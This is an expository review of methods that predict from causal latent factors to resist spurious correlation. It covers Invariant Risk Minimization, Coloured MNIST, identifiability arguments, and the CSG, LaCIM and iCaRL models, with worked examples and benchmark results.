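# Predicting from causal latent factors only as a defence against spurious correlation

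## Spurious correlation and the idea of predicting from causal factors only

A machine learning model trained to predict a label will use any feature of the input that helps on its training examples, including features that merely happen to accompany the label. When such a correlation no longer holds in new data, the model's accuracy drops, sometimes to well below chance. Predicting from causal latent factors is meant to prevent this common failure by separating the hidden factors that causally affect the label from all the others and using only the causal ones.

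Researchers call the unreliable link a spurious correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the usual illustration, a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on them can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. By the paper's informal test, a correlation is spurious if no one would expect it to continue unchanged in new data.

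Spurious correlations are best known from image classifiers, but they also affect language models and vision-language models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn, during reinforcement learning, to associate irrelevant cues with particular tools. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers planted links between family names and personal attributes in a training set. The resulting language models gave confident false answers that followed these links, and existing detection methods missed those answers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is a benchmark of similar failures in large vision-language models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists several communities that work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members.

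### The factors, the environments and the proposal

Let x be the input, such as an image, and y the label. The input depends on two hidden factors. The causal factor s has a causal effect on the label; in the cow example, it is the animal's shape. The non-causal factor z has no causal effect on the label but may be correlated with it; in the example, it is the landscape. An unknown mixing function g combines the two factors into the input, so x = g(s, z), possibly with some noise. The learner receives only x and y.

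Data come from environments, which are sources that each have their own distribution. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues suppose one country where 80% of cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. Ordinary training ignores this difference, pooling the data and looking for the predictor f with the lowest average error. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If R_e(f) is the expected error of f in environment e, ERM minimises the sum of R_e(f) over the training environments. Researchers in this field have a harder goal, which is to keep the largest R_e(f) low over all the environments the predictor might meet, including ones absent from training. Arjovsky points out in his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that ERM was not designed for this. Its guarantees assume that test data come from the same distribution as training data.

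Some assumption has to connect the environments, or nothing learned in one would apply in another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, assume that two mechanisms are the same in every environment: P(x | s, z), which produces the image, and P(y | s), which produces the label. Only P(s, z), how often shapes and landscapes occur together, changes. For example, a given cow on a given field produces the same image and label in any country, but the number of cows standing on grass varies. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, make nearly the same assumption and attribute the changing part to unobserved common causes, such as a photographer's habit of going out at certain times and in certain weather.

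From this follows a proposal in three steps:

1. Model the factors. Fit a model in which s and z together produce x, while s alone produces y.
2. Identify s. Establish that the data and the assumptions single out s, so that what the model has learned under that name is not a blend of s and z.
3. Predict from s alone. Given a new x, infer its s and apply P(y | s).

Liu and colleagues model z even though the last step discards it. They argue that a model without a separate place for z would mix it into s, because the two are correlated.

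### A worked example: shape and colour

Arjovsky and colleagues also built the field's standard toy problem, Coloured MNIST, from MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flip it with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label, so shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. They then assign one colour, red or green, to each label, and give each image the colour of its final label with probability 0.8 in one training environment, 0.9 in a second and 0.1 in the test environment.

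Each image can be reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, without losing the essentials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses this simplified version. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in a single training environment, and shape and colour are independent given the label, multiplying the probabilities gives the share of examples of each type.

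| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| No | Yes | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| No | No | 2.5% | 22.5% |

When shape and colour point to the same label, the odds that it is correct are 27 to 1 in the training data, so the choice between the two features matters only when they disagree. They disagree in 30% of training examples. Colour is right in 22.5% of all training examples and shape in the other 7.5%, so the odds are 3 to 1 for colour. The best predictor on the training distribution therefore follows colour every time. Its accuracy is 90% in training but 10% in the test, while a predictor that follows shape scores 75% in both.

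More training data would not help, because ERM already finds the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. Kamath and colleagues do the same calculation with both of the original training environments and squared loss. Colour still determines the sign of the ERM predictor's output, so the predictor is wrong 90% of the time after the flip, with a loss of 0.985. The shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.375, and a predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. On the actual images, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% training accuracy and 17.1% test accuracy for a network trained by ERM. Their own method largely closed this gap.

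Shape alone is not the best rule in the test environment either, since someone who knew about the flip could answer with the opposite of colour and score 90%. The reason to prefer shape is its worst-case accuracy. If colour matches the label half the time, colour carries no information and no rule can beat 75%, so no rule can guarantee more than 75% across all environments. Shape scores 75% in every environment, but this is 15 points lower than colour would score wherever the training correlation persists.

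### Whether z adds anything once s is known

That drawback depends on a property of Coloured MNIST that many real problems lack. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) sorts spurious correlations by how much information the stable features carry about the label.

If s is fully informative, z is linked to the label only through s. Formally, y is independent of x given s. A learner that observed s perfectly could therefore ignore z without losing accuracy in any environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) gives a version of Coloured MNIST with this property. It pairs each digit with a random colour, then, in one training environment, keeps matching pairs with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. Colour again matches the label 90% of the time there, but P(y | x) is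 the same in every environment because the digit determines the label.

If s is only partly informative about the label, z can provide information that s does not. This is true of standard Coloured MNIST, because the colour is based on the final label, after the random flip. If a picture of a 3 has the colour that usually goes with high digits, the odds are 3 to 1 that the flip changed its label. Even a learner that recognised the shape perfectly could therefore predict the label better by also using the colour.

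In the models of Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, the label depends on s alone and z is linked to it only through s, so they describe the fully informative case. Standard Coloured MNIST, a widely used demonstration, does not fit that description because its label is one of the causes of the input.

Ahuja and colleagues hold that most datasets with human labels are fully informative, since people label a digit by its shape and ignore its colour. They make an exception for blurred objects, where the labeller may also rely on the background. The cows and camels example is fully informative too. Arjovsky notes in his thesis that shape correlates perfectly with the label in that example, while green pasture has a correlation of only 0.9, so ERM would learn to use shape if it had unlimited data from even one sufficiently varied environment.

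### Why training relies on z even when s would suffice

Networks do use the background in such problems, and there are several reasons.

One difficulty is that a model has to infer s from x, and the inference is often uncertain. Liu and colleagues show a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5. Which reading is more probable depends on how common each combination of factors is, and this differs between environments. Suppose the label always equals the true shape, but blur means the model reads the shape correctly only 75% of the time. Suppose also that the background matches the true shape 90% of the time, independently of the reading errors. The table above then applies unchanged, with "shape as read" in place of shape, and the best training predictor follows the background. So z can be the best available clue to s even if it is irrelevant to the label once s is known.

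Limited data is another cause of spurious correlations in trained models. Large networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so many different settings fit the training set perfectly, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to end at one of the simpler ones. For example, grass is easier to learn than the outline of a cow because it is a local texture, while the outline spans most of the picture. Arjovsky thinks this preference for easy features is probably the main reason large models pick up spurious correlations, though he presents this as a belief, not a result.

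In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether classifiers rely on z only when it is easier to learn than s. They defined tasks that rule out the usual explanations for this reliance. In these tasks, s determines the label completely, z takes only two values, and s and z are independent given the label. In their main example, a linear boundary on s alone also separates the classes. Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent still put weight on z, and the authors identified two mechanisms that cause this.

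The geometric one arises because gradient descent on separable data, given enough time, approaches the max-margin classifier, which separates every example by a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the size of these weights grows with the number of examples. A classifier that uses s alone must separate the whole training set, which requires large weights, of size W_all. Adding a modest weight on z allows smaller weights overall, because z handles the majority of examples, those in which it agrees with the label, and the weights on s then need only separate the small minority, at a much smaller size W_min. With z coded as +1 or −1, they prove that the weight on z is at least 1 − 2√(W_min/W_all). If the minority needs a sixteenth of the weight that the full set needs, the bound is 0.5. As the minority shrinks, the bound approaches 1, and at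 that level reversing the background is enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The statistical mechanism concerns the path training takes to its final solution. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally, so if z agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the weight on z moves in proportion to 2p − 1. Later the gradients shrink, and the share of the output that depends on z declines only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly for stronger correlations. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with equal numbers of aligned and misaligned examples and duplicated the aligned ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one, which left the geometry of the data unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced set nonetheless relied more on z, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour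 photographs.

The proofs cover only linear models, and in these simple tasks a linear model does not rely on z when both skews are absent. Still, the proofs give reason to doubt that a model will ignore z just because s is sufficiently predictive. This is an argument for separating the factors explicitly, if they can be separated.

### Identifiability, and why unlabelled data are not enough

Whether the second step of the proposal can succeed depends on whether the model is identifiable. Sun and colleagues define a model with parameters θ as identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observed data are the same: p_θ(x, y) = p_θ′(x, y) implies θ = θ′. If two different settings produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

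The latent factors don't need to be recovered exactly. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) accepts recovery up to trivial transformations, such as reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately. Prediction from causal factors requires even less, because the learned version of s may be a stretched or relabelled copy of the real one, as long as no information about z is mixed into it.

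Even this weaker demand fails if the learner has only unlabelled inputs, and two Gaussian factors are enough to show it. Let s and z be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x = g(s, z). Now define two new factors by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

s′ = (s + z)/√2 and z′ = (s − z)/√2.

Both s′ and z′ have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so s′ and z′ have the same joint distribution as s and z. The original factors can be recovered as s = (s′ + z′)/√2 and z = (s′ − z′)/√2. Substituting these into g gives a new mixing function g′ with g′(s′, z′) = g(s, z) = x, so both descriptions produce the same distribution of images. But half the variance of s′ comes from z, so a model that learned s′ in place of s would fit the inputs perfectly while every prediction it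 made from s′ depended on the background. Rotating s and z by any other angle would also leave their joint distribution unchanged.

Statisticians have known this for decades as the rotation problem of factor analysis. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews the classical solution, independent component analysis, which recovers the factors when they are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. These assumptions about the factors are no longer enough if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

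Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent hidden factors whose distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. The proof reuses the rotation, and it covers non-Gaussian factors by making them Gaussian first. It passes each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform, and then through the inverse of the normal one, which makes it Gaussian. It then rotates the factors with a matrix that has no zero entries and undoes the first two operations.

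A method that receives only x therefore cannot distinguish the separated description from the entangled one, whatever its training objective. Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time did not exploit such structure reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven datasets, and found that the random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without access to the true factors.

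Labels break the symmetry in the Gaussian example. If y depends on s alone, it depends on both s′ and z′ in the rotated description, so a method that lets y have only one hidden cause can reject that description. But the example assumes that s and z are independent, whereas a spurious correlation arises only when s and z are dependent.

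## Finding the causal factor in one training distribution: the Causal Semantic Generative model

A model can use labels to distinguish s from z even when the two are correlated, provided several strong assumptions hold. Liu and colleagues proved this for their Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG), published at NeurIPS in 2021. Their theorem needs only one training distribution, whereas most related methods need labelled data from several environments. In their experiments, CSG's improvement over ordinary training was large on an artificial task and smaller on standard image benchmarks.

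A CSG multiplies three distributions:

p(s, z, x, y) = p(s, z) · p(x | s, z) · p(y | s).

The prior p(s, z) gives the frequency of each combination of factors, such as a desk in an office. As before, the prior changes between environments and the two mechanisms stay fixed.

### The argument for each arrow

Liu and colleagues justify this structure with the example of a photographer who takes a picture x of a scene and gives it a label y. They count A as a cause of B if an outside intervention on A can change B, while an intervention on B cannot change A. This test gives four results:

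- There is no arrow between x and y. Breaking a sensor in the camera changes the picture but not the photographer's label, and distracting the photographer may spoil the label but leaves the picture alone. The correlation between x and y must therefore come from hidden factors behind both.
- Arrows run from the hidden factors to x and y. A different object would have led to a different picture and a different label, while a broken camera does not change the object.
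- There is no arrow from z to y, because a new background changes the picture but not the right label.
- A link without a direction joins s and z. Desks tend to stand in offices and beds in bedrooms, but moving a desk into a bedroom turns neither the desk into a bed nor the room into an office. Several earlier models assumed that the two factors were independent, which excludes spurious correlation from the start.

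The missing arrow from x to y is the most doubtful of these. The photographer sees the scene itself, but the people who label image datasets usually see only the picture, so a broken camera could well change their answer. Liu and colleagues reply that human vision extracts features such as shape directly from the picture, so the label still results from s. That seems right for clear pictures, but not for the blurred ones that Ahuja and colleagues treat as an exception. In those, z can affect the label through x.

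### Fixed mechanisms do not give fixed inference

The mechanisms run from the factors to the image, but a predictor has to go the other way. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of factors once the image is known:

p(s, z | x) ∝ p(s, z) · p(x | s, z).

The mechanism on the right is the same in every environment, but the prior changes, so the correct inference can change too. Suppose someone writing a 3 and someone writing a 5 are equally likely to produce the ambiguous digit mentioned earlier. The probability that it is a 3 is then 80% where 3s are four times as common as 5s, and 20% where 5s are four times as common as 3s.

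This can happen even if s and z are independent everywhere. A dark patch in a photograph may be a dark object in normal light or a pale object in shadow. In a place with more shadow, a pale object becomes the more likely explanation, even though the objects themselves are the same.

Liu and colleagues use "causal invariance" to mean that the mechanisms stay the same across environments, and "inference invariance" to mean that the inference of s from x does. The two coincide when the mechanism is nearly noiseless and invertible, because then only one combination of factors could have produced the image and the prior does not affect the inference. Many competing methods, including domain-adversarial training, use one feature extractor for all environments and so assume inference invariance. Liu and colleagues consider causal invariance the safer assumption because it also holds for ambiguous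 images.

### The training objective

Ideally, training would choose the CSG that gives the observed pairs (x, y) the highest probability. That probability is an integral over all values of s and z, which is too expensive to compute. Liu and colleagues use a standard substitute, the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the true log probability and is easier to maximise. It needs an inference network q(s, z | x) that guesses the factors from the image. For each training pair, the objective is

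log q(y | x) + E[ w · ( log p(x | s, z) + log p(s, z) − log q(s, z | x) ) ],

where E is the average over guesses drawn from q(s, z | x) and w = p(y | s) / q(y | x). Each part has its own job:

- log q(y | x) rewards correct labels, as in ordinary classifier training. The prediction q(y | x) is the average of p(y | s) over the guesses, so it has to pass through s.
- The weight w is larger for guesses whose s makes the observed label likely. It lets the training label correct the guesses without a second inference network that takes y as an input.
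- log p(x | s, z) rewards factors from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The background has to be rebuilt as well, which gives the model a reason to use z.
- log p(s, z) rewards combinations that are common under the prior, and it also trains the prior to match the correlation in the training data.
- −log q(s, z | x) rewards spread in the guesses, which keeps the network from settling on a single reading of an ambiguous image.

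### Three ways to predict

The basic CSG predicts with the inference network it learned in training, so it still applies the training prior, including the spurious correlation, to any ambiguous image.

A variant called CSG-ind replaces that prior with p(s)p(z), the product of the separate distributions of s and z. Desks and beds stay as common as before, but which one appears no longer depends on the room. Liu and colleagues compare this to a randomised experiment and recommend it as a cautious choice when nothing is known about the test environment. CSG-ind trains a network for the independent prior directly and fits the training data by reweighting each of the network's guesses at s and z by p(s, z) / (p(s)p(z)).

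If unlabelled test images are available, CSG-DA (for domain adaptation) can fit a new prior p̃(s, z) to them instead of guessing one. It keeps both mechanisms and continues to train on the labelled data. Liu and colleagues prove that if training has identified s and the new prior reproduces the distribution of test images exactly, the resulting predictions are the best possible for the test environment.

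CSG-ind has a weaker basis, because the identification theorem below ensures that the learned s does not depend on z but allows the learned z to depend on s. Suppose the model learns s′ = s and z′ = z + s, which the theorem permits. If s′ and z′ are independent, then z = z′ − s′ is negatively correlated with s. The supposedly neutral prior would then imply that the training correlation had reversed. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) raises a related problem for models that separate content from style. A style code can still depend on the content when its overall distribution looks right, so sampling the two independently is not justified.

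### The identification theorem

The theorem assumes that the image is x = g(s, z) + μ, where μ is noise independent of the factors. The label has an expected value h(s), which for a classification task is the list of class probabilities. The other conditions are:

- The mixing function g is invertible, so different factors give different noise-free images, and h is one-to-one, so different values of s give different expected labels. Both functions are smooth, with bounded derivatives.
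- log p(s, z) is bounded, as are its first and second derivatives.
- The noise μ is either vanishingly small or has a suitable known distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- The learned model fits perfectly: p(x, y) = p*(x, y), where p* is the true distribution. In practice this would take infinite data.

The learned causal factor is therefore s′ = φ(s) for some continuous, invertible function φ, which is enough to predict from s.

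The proof is short when the noise distribution is known. Since the learned and true models have the same noise and the same p(x, y), the noise can be removed mathematically from both. The two models must then have the same distribution of noise-free images and the same expected label for each image. For any true pair (s, z), let s′ and z′ be the factors that the learned model assigns to the noise-free image g(s, z). The expected labels are equal, so h(s) = h′(s′), where h′ is the learned label function. Since h(s) does not change with z, h′(s′) cannot either, and because h′ is one-to-one, s′ cannot change with z.

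The CSG theorem does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the missing arrow from z to y breaks the symmetry between s and z, and because the CSG theorem recovers s only as a block, without separating its components.

### Overlap

The last step of the proof compares images with the same s and different z, so the training distribution has to contain such images. This overlap condition requires every value of s to occur with a range of values of z. Liu and colleagues impose it through the bounded log prior, which rules out combinations with zero probability density because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

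Suppose every desk in the training data is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom. Then a model in which the label refers to the furniture and one in which it refers to the room give exactly the same p(x, y). Their predictions differ for a desk in a bedroom, but no training image shows one. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help tell the two models apart.

The theorem requires only a few exceptions because it assumes infinite data. But in a finite sample where three of ten thousand images show a desk in a bedroom, the wrong model would fit almost as well as the right one.

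### Does mixing z into s make inference noisier?

Liu and colleagues also explain the theorem intuitively. If the learned s contained some of z, the natural variation in z would make the inferred s noisier. Predictions would get worse, and the model would no longer fit the data perfectly.

A small calculation supports this for noiseless images. Let s and z each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, let the label be s plus some noise, and let the learned factor be the mixture s + z. The best prediction of s from this mixture leaves a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance of s unexplained, while the correct factor leaves none. The unexplained share is 10% at ρ = 0.8, 1% at ρ = 0.98, and zero at ρ = 1, as with the desks and offices. Mixing therefore harms prediction least where the spurious correlation is strongest.

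The intuition can fail when images are noisy, because information about z can then improve the inference of s. Suppose the image consists of x₁ = s + noise and x₂ = z + noise, where each noise term has variance 1 and the correlation between s and z is ρ = 0.8. Predicting s from x₁ alone leaves 50% of its variance unexplained, while the best prediction from both, about 0.40x₁ + 0.24x₂, leaves 40%.

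A CSG with the correct noise level can handle this, because it treats x₂ only as a clue to s. But a rival model could assume that the image has no noise and take 0.40x₁ + 0.24x₂ as its causal factor. If all the variables are Gaussian, the rival reproduces p(x, y) exactly, with an invertible mixing function and a one-to-one label function, even though its causal factor contains z. Only knowledge of the noise rules it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this part of their proof needs the noise distribution to be known. They regard this as a minor requirement, because noise is easier to specify than a mixing function. They also prove that, under slightly stronger assumptions, leakage of z into the learned s is at most proportional to the noise variance, so a mistake about the noise does little harm if the noise is small.

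*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) is much more pessimistic about learning from a single pooled dataset. In its example, shape agrees with a binary label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 85% of the time. The process used to make the Coloured MNIST training set produces these data. In another process, colour determines the label with some noise, and the label then determines shape, with 80% agreement in one environment and 70% in the other. If the environments are equally large, the two processes give identical pooled data, but the causal feature is shape in the first and colour in the second.

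Lin and colleagues also tested this on images. An existing method that guesses the environments from pooled data scored 67.2% on a test set where shape was the causal feature, but 17.8% on a version where colour was causal.

The two theorems are compatible because both processes in this example have an arrow from the label to the spurious feature, which a CSG forbids. But a CSG would do badly on such data, including standard Coloured MNIST. Each feature helps predict the label even when the other is known, so a CSG that inferred both without error would have to treat both as causal.

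### The error bound

Liu and colleagues also bound the error of a correctly identified CSG in a new environment. Let ŷ(x) be its prediction and ỹ(x) the best prediction for the new environment, whose prior is p̃. Up to terms that are negligible for small noise,

E‖ŷ(x) − ỹ(x)‖² ≤ σ⁴ · B₁⁴ · B₂² · E‖∇ log( p̃(s, z) / p(s, z) )‖²,

with both averages taken over the new environment. The factors have the following meanings:

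- σ² is the variance of the image noise. If it halves, the bound falls to a quarter, and without noise the prior no longer affects the prediction.
- B₁ is the largest rate at which the inferred factors change when the noise-free image changes. It is large if two very different scenes can look almost alike.
- B₂ is the largest rate at which the expected label changes with s.
- The last factor, known as the Fisher divergence, measures how much the prior has changed. It becomes very large if the new environment contains combinations that were rare in training.

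Under the paper's formula for Gaussian priors, the last factor can grow quickly with the training correlation between s and z. If s and z each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the new environment, the factor is about 1.1 for a training correlation of 0.5, 81 for 0.9 and 9,800 for 0.99.

However, the bound gives the basic CSG no advantage over ERM. The CSG's prediction ŷ(x) is the expected label given x in the training distribution, and ERM with a flexible model and squared loss converges to the same function as data grow. Identification makes it possible to change the prior while keeping the mechanisms, as CSG-ind and CSG-DA do. Liu and colleagues argue that CSG-ind will generally have a smaller bound, because an independent prior covers more combinations and is less likely to miss those in the test data.

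### Shifted-MNIST

For the main demonstration, Liu and colleagues used the 0s and 1s from MNIST. In the training data, they shifted each 0 about 5 pixels to the left and each 1 about 5 pixels to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. In one test set, they left the digits in their original position. In the other, they shifted each digit horizontally by a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, whatever its class. The simple networks had no built-in tolerance for shifts, and the classifier trained in the ordinary way was larger to compensate for the CSG's decoder.

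The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 10 runs. The column "no split" is a control in which all the hidden factors may affect the label. The last three rows are averages over the four tasks in each image benchmark.

| Test data | Ordinary training | No split | Basic CSG | CSG-ind | CSG-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted-MNIST, undisplaced | 42.9 | 53.0 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 97.6 |
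| Shifted-MNIST, randomly displaced | 47.8 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 72.0 |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 78.9 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 80.8 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

On Shifted-MNIST, ordinary training did worse than guessing, which would score about 50%. Most of the CSG's improvement on the undisplaced digits came from splitting the factors, since the control without the split reached only 53.0%. The independent prior added about one point, well within the variation between runs. Adapting the prior to unlabelled test images helped much more. Four older adaptation methods that also used those images scored between 40.4% and 41.9%, slightly below ordinary training.

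When the digits were randomly displaced, the basic CSG's lead over ordinary training shrank from 38.5 points to 13.9. The adapted model, at 72.0% accuracy, also made many errors for a task as easy as telling a 0 from a 1.

The theorem probably does not explain these results. Liu and colleagues point out that each digit appears in a range of positions, as identification requires. But the two ranges are centred 10 standard deviations apart. Among the 5,923 training 0s, the expected number within half a pixel of the centre is about 0.02. In the training sample, the side of the image therefore predicts the label as well as the digit's shape does, just as the room does when every desk is in an office. The two distributions do overlap, because a Gaussian density is never zero, but it would take millions of images to see the overlap. The architecture and the training procedure probably explain more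 of the success on the undisplaced digits than the identification argument does.

### Photographs and drawings

The other benchmarks contain ordinary images. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes from three photo collections, VLCS has five classes from four collections, and PACS has seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For PACS and VLCS, Liu and colleagues pooled three of the four sources for training and tested on the remaining one.

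The gains over ordinary training average two to five points but are uneven. On PACS, the basic CSG gained 6.5 points on cartoons, 1.6 on sketches and 0.4 on art, and lost 0.1 on photographs. Liu and colleagues copied the figures for ordinary training from earlier papers, so some of the difference may come from implementation differences. The control without the split is a cleaner comparison because they ran it in their own code. Against it, the basic CSG gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points on average and CSG-ind 0.6 to 0.8, so splitting the factors, the method's central idea, made little difference on real images.

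Even these gains may come partly from pooling. When Liu and colleagues trained on a single PACS style and tested on art, the advantage nearly vanished. Ordinary training scored 78.9% from cartoons, 73.1% from photographs and 64.2% from sketches, while the basic CSG scored 78.4%, 73.5% and 63.7%. They attribute this to a single style showing too little variety in z for each class, which is consistent with the overlap condition. Their best results on PACS therefore come from data already collected from several environments, although the method did not use the environment labels.

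The networks also did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For Shifted-MNIST, the learned s had 50 dimensions, while the prediction for a two-class label is a single probability, and no continuous function can map 50 dimensions one-to-one into a single dimension. Without a one-to-one mapping, the learned s can contain information about z in directions that do not affect the label.

The training objective also gave little weight to fitting the images, so it was far from requiring a perfect fit to p(x, y). Liu and colleagues multiplied the generative part of the objective by 10⁻⁴ on Shifted-MNIST and by 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ in the tests on photographs and drawings. Some reduction is needed because an image has far more dimensions than a label. But each photograph or drawing has about 150,000 pixel values, so at a weight of 10⁻⁸, a loss of one unit per value would add only 0.0015 to the objective.

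### What later work found

Later researchers kept the idea of a causal part but often changed the method. *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) also starts from one training environment but simulates a second and analyses how the two differ. *Identifying Semantic Component for Robust Molecular Property Prediction* is closer to the CSG because it uses a generative model that divides the hidden factors of molecules into relevant and irrelevant parts.

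The most informative later evidence is about the generative part of the objective. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models of p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and chose the label under which a new input was most probable. These classifiers beat ERM on five benchmarks. On Waterbirds, where the background is correlated with the type of bird, worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background that the model handles worst, rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. The method doesn't separate s from z, has no identification theorem, and models the input as depending on the label, the direction that Liu and colleagues rejected.

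Li and colleagues also tried an objective closer to the CSG's. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, they trained a text model to predict both the comment and the label that followed it, thus fitting p(x) and p(y | x). Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% for training on the label alone. When they placed the label before the comment, so that the same architecture learned p(x | y), worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 79.8%. The model that predicted the comment and then the label had no split between s and z, so it is closest to the control without the split, which also helped little on Shifted-MNIST. These results suggest that modelling the input alongside the label is not enough to stop a classifier from using z.

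Li and colleagues attribute the success of generative classifiers, which model p(x | y), to their training signal. An ordinary classifier learns little more from the majority of examples once a shortcut classifies them correctly, while a generative classifier still has to model the whole input. In simulated data, however, the generative classifier did consistently worse than the ordinary one, both on the training distribution and outside it, when they raised the standard deviation of the causal feature from 0.15 to 0.6.

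## Using several environments to identify the causal factor: LaCIM and iCaRL

A CSG has to separate s from z within a single distribution, and the stronger their correlation, the fewer examples it has in which they disagree. Data from several environments provide more evidence, because a spurious correlation often varies in strength between environments while the causal link stays the same. In the two countries where pasture appears behind 80% and 90% of cows, it might appear behind 20% and 10% of camels. If the two animals are equally common, a picture with pasture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. A rule based on the animal's shape is right in both countries, but no single rule based on the landscape gives both probabilities.

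Environment labels also distinguish the two processes in Lin and colleagues' puzzle, which produce identical pooled data. When the environments are kept separate, colour's link to the label changes across environments in one process, and shape's link changes in the other.

Two methods from 2021 use such changes to identify s when the mixing function is nonlinear. *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, by Sun, Wu and colleagues, presents the published version of LaCIM (latent causal invariance models), which learns s and z together with the label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Lu, Wu and colleagues, proposes iCaRL (invariant causal representation learning), which recovers all the hidden factors and then works out which of them cause the label. Both methods build on the identifiable variational autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues.

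### The diversity condition in a small case

A variational autoencoder is a generative model with a decoder and an inference network, and the CSG is a version of it that includes labels. Ordinary variational autoencoders are not identifiable, for the reason given in the rotation example. Khemakhem and colleagues solved this by letting the distribution of the factors depend on an extra observed variable, such as the environment. They assumed the factors are independent of each other once this variable is known.

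In that example, the rotated factors s′ = (s + z)/√2 and z′ = (s − z)/√2 are independent because s and z both have variance 1. In a second environment where s has variance 4 and z still has variance 1, the covariance of s′ and z′ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Requiring the factors to be independent in both environments therefore rules out the rotated pair.

The general argument works by subtraction. Let s and z be Gaussian with mean 0, and let their variances in environment e be v_e and w_e. If the image x = g(s, z) has no noise, its log density is

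log p_e(x) = −s²/(2v_e) − z²/(2w_e) + J(x) + constant,

where J(x) accounts for the way g stretches space. The mixing function is the same everywhere, so J(x) cancels when the log density for environment 1 is subtracted:

log p_e(x) − log p₁(x) = α_e s² + β_e z² + constant,

with α_e = (1/v₁ − 1/v_e)/2 and β_e = (1/w₁ − 1/w_e)/2. A rival model with factors s′ and z′ that fits every environment must produce the same difference. For environments 2 and 3 this gives two equations:

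α₂s² + β₂z² = α₂′s′² + β₂′z′² + constant

α₃s² + β₃z² = α₃′s′² + β₃′z′² + constant

The equations can be solved for s² and z² if α₂β₃ − α₃β₂ is not zero. This diversity condition means that the matrix of differences has full rank, so the changes in one parameter are not a fixed multiple of the changes in the other.

Suppose both variances are 1 in environment 1, only the variance of s halves in environment 2, and only that of z halves in environment 3. Then (α₂, β₂) = (−½, 0) and (α₃, β₃) = (0, −½), so the test value is ¼ and the equations have a solution. If both variances instead halve in environment 2 and fall to a third in environment 3, the pairs are (−½, −½) and (−1, −1), and the test value is 0. The data then determine only s² + z², which a rotation leaves unchanged. So if both variances always change in the same proportion, three environments can be no better than one for separating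 s from z.

Solving the equations gives s² = a·s′² + b·z′² + c for some constants a, b and c. Since s² is a square, it is never negative, and it equals zero along a whole line of factor values, wherever s = 0. If a and b were both nonzero, the right-hand side would either become negative somewhere or equal zero at no more than one point. One of them must therefore be zero, so the true s is a rescaled copy of either s′ or z′.

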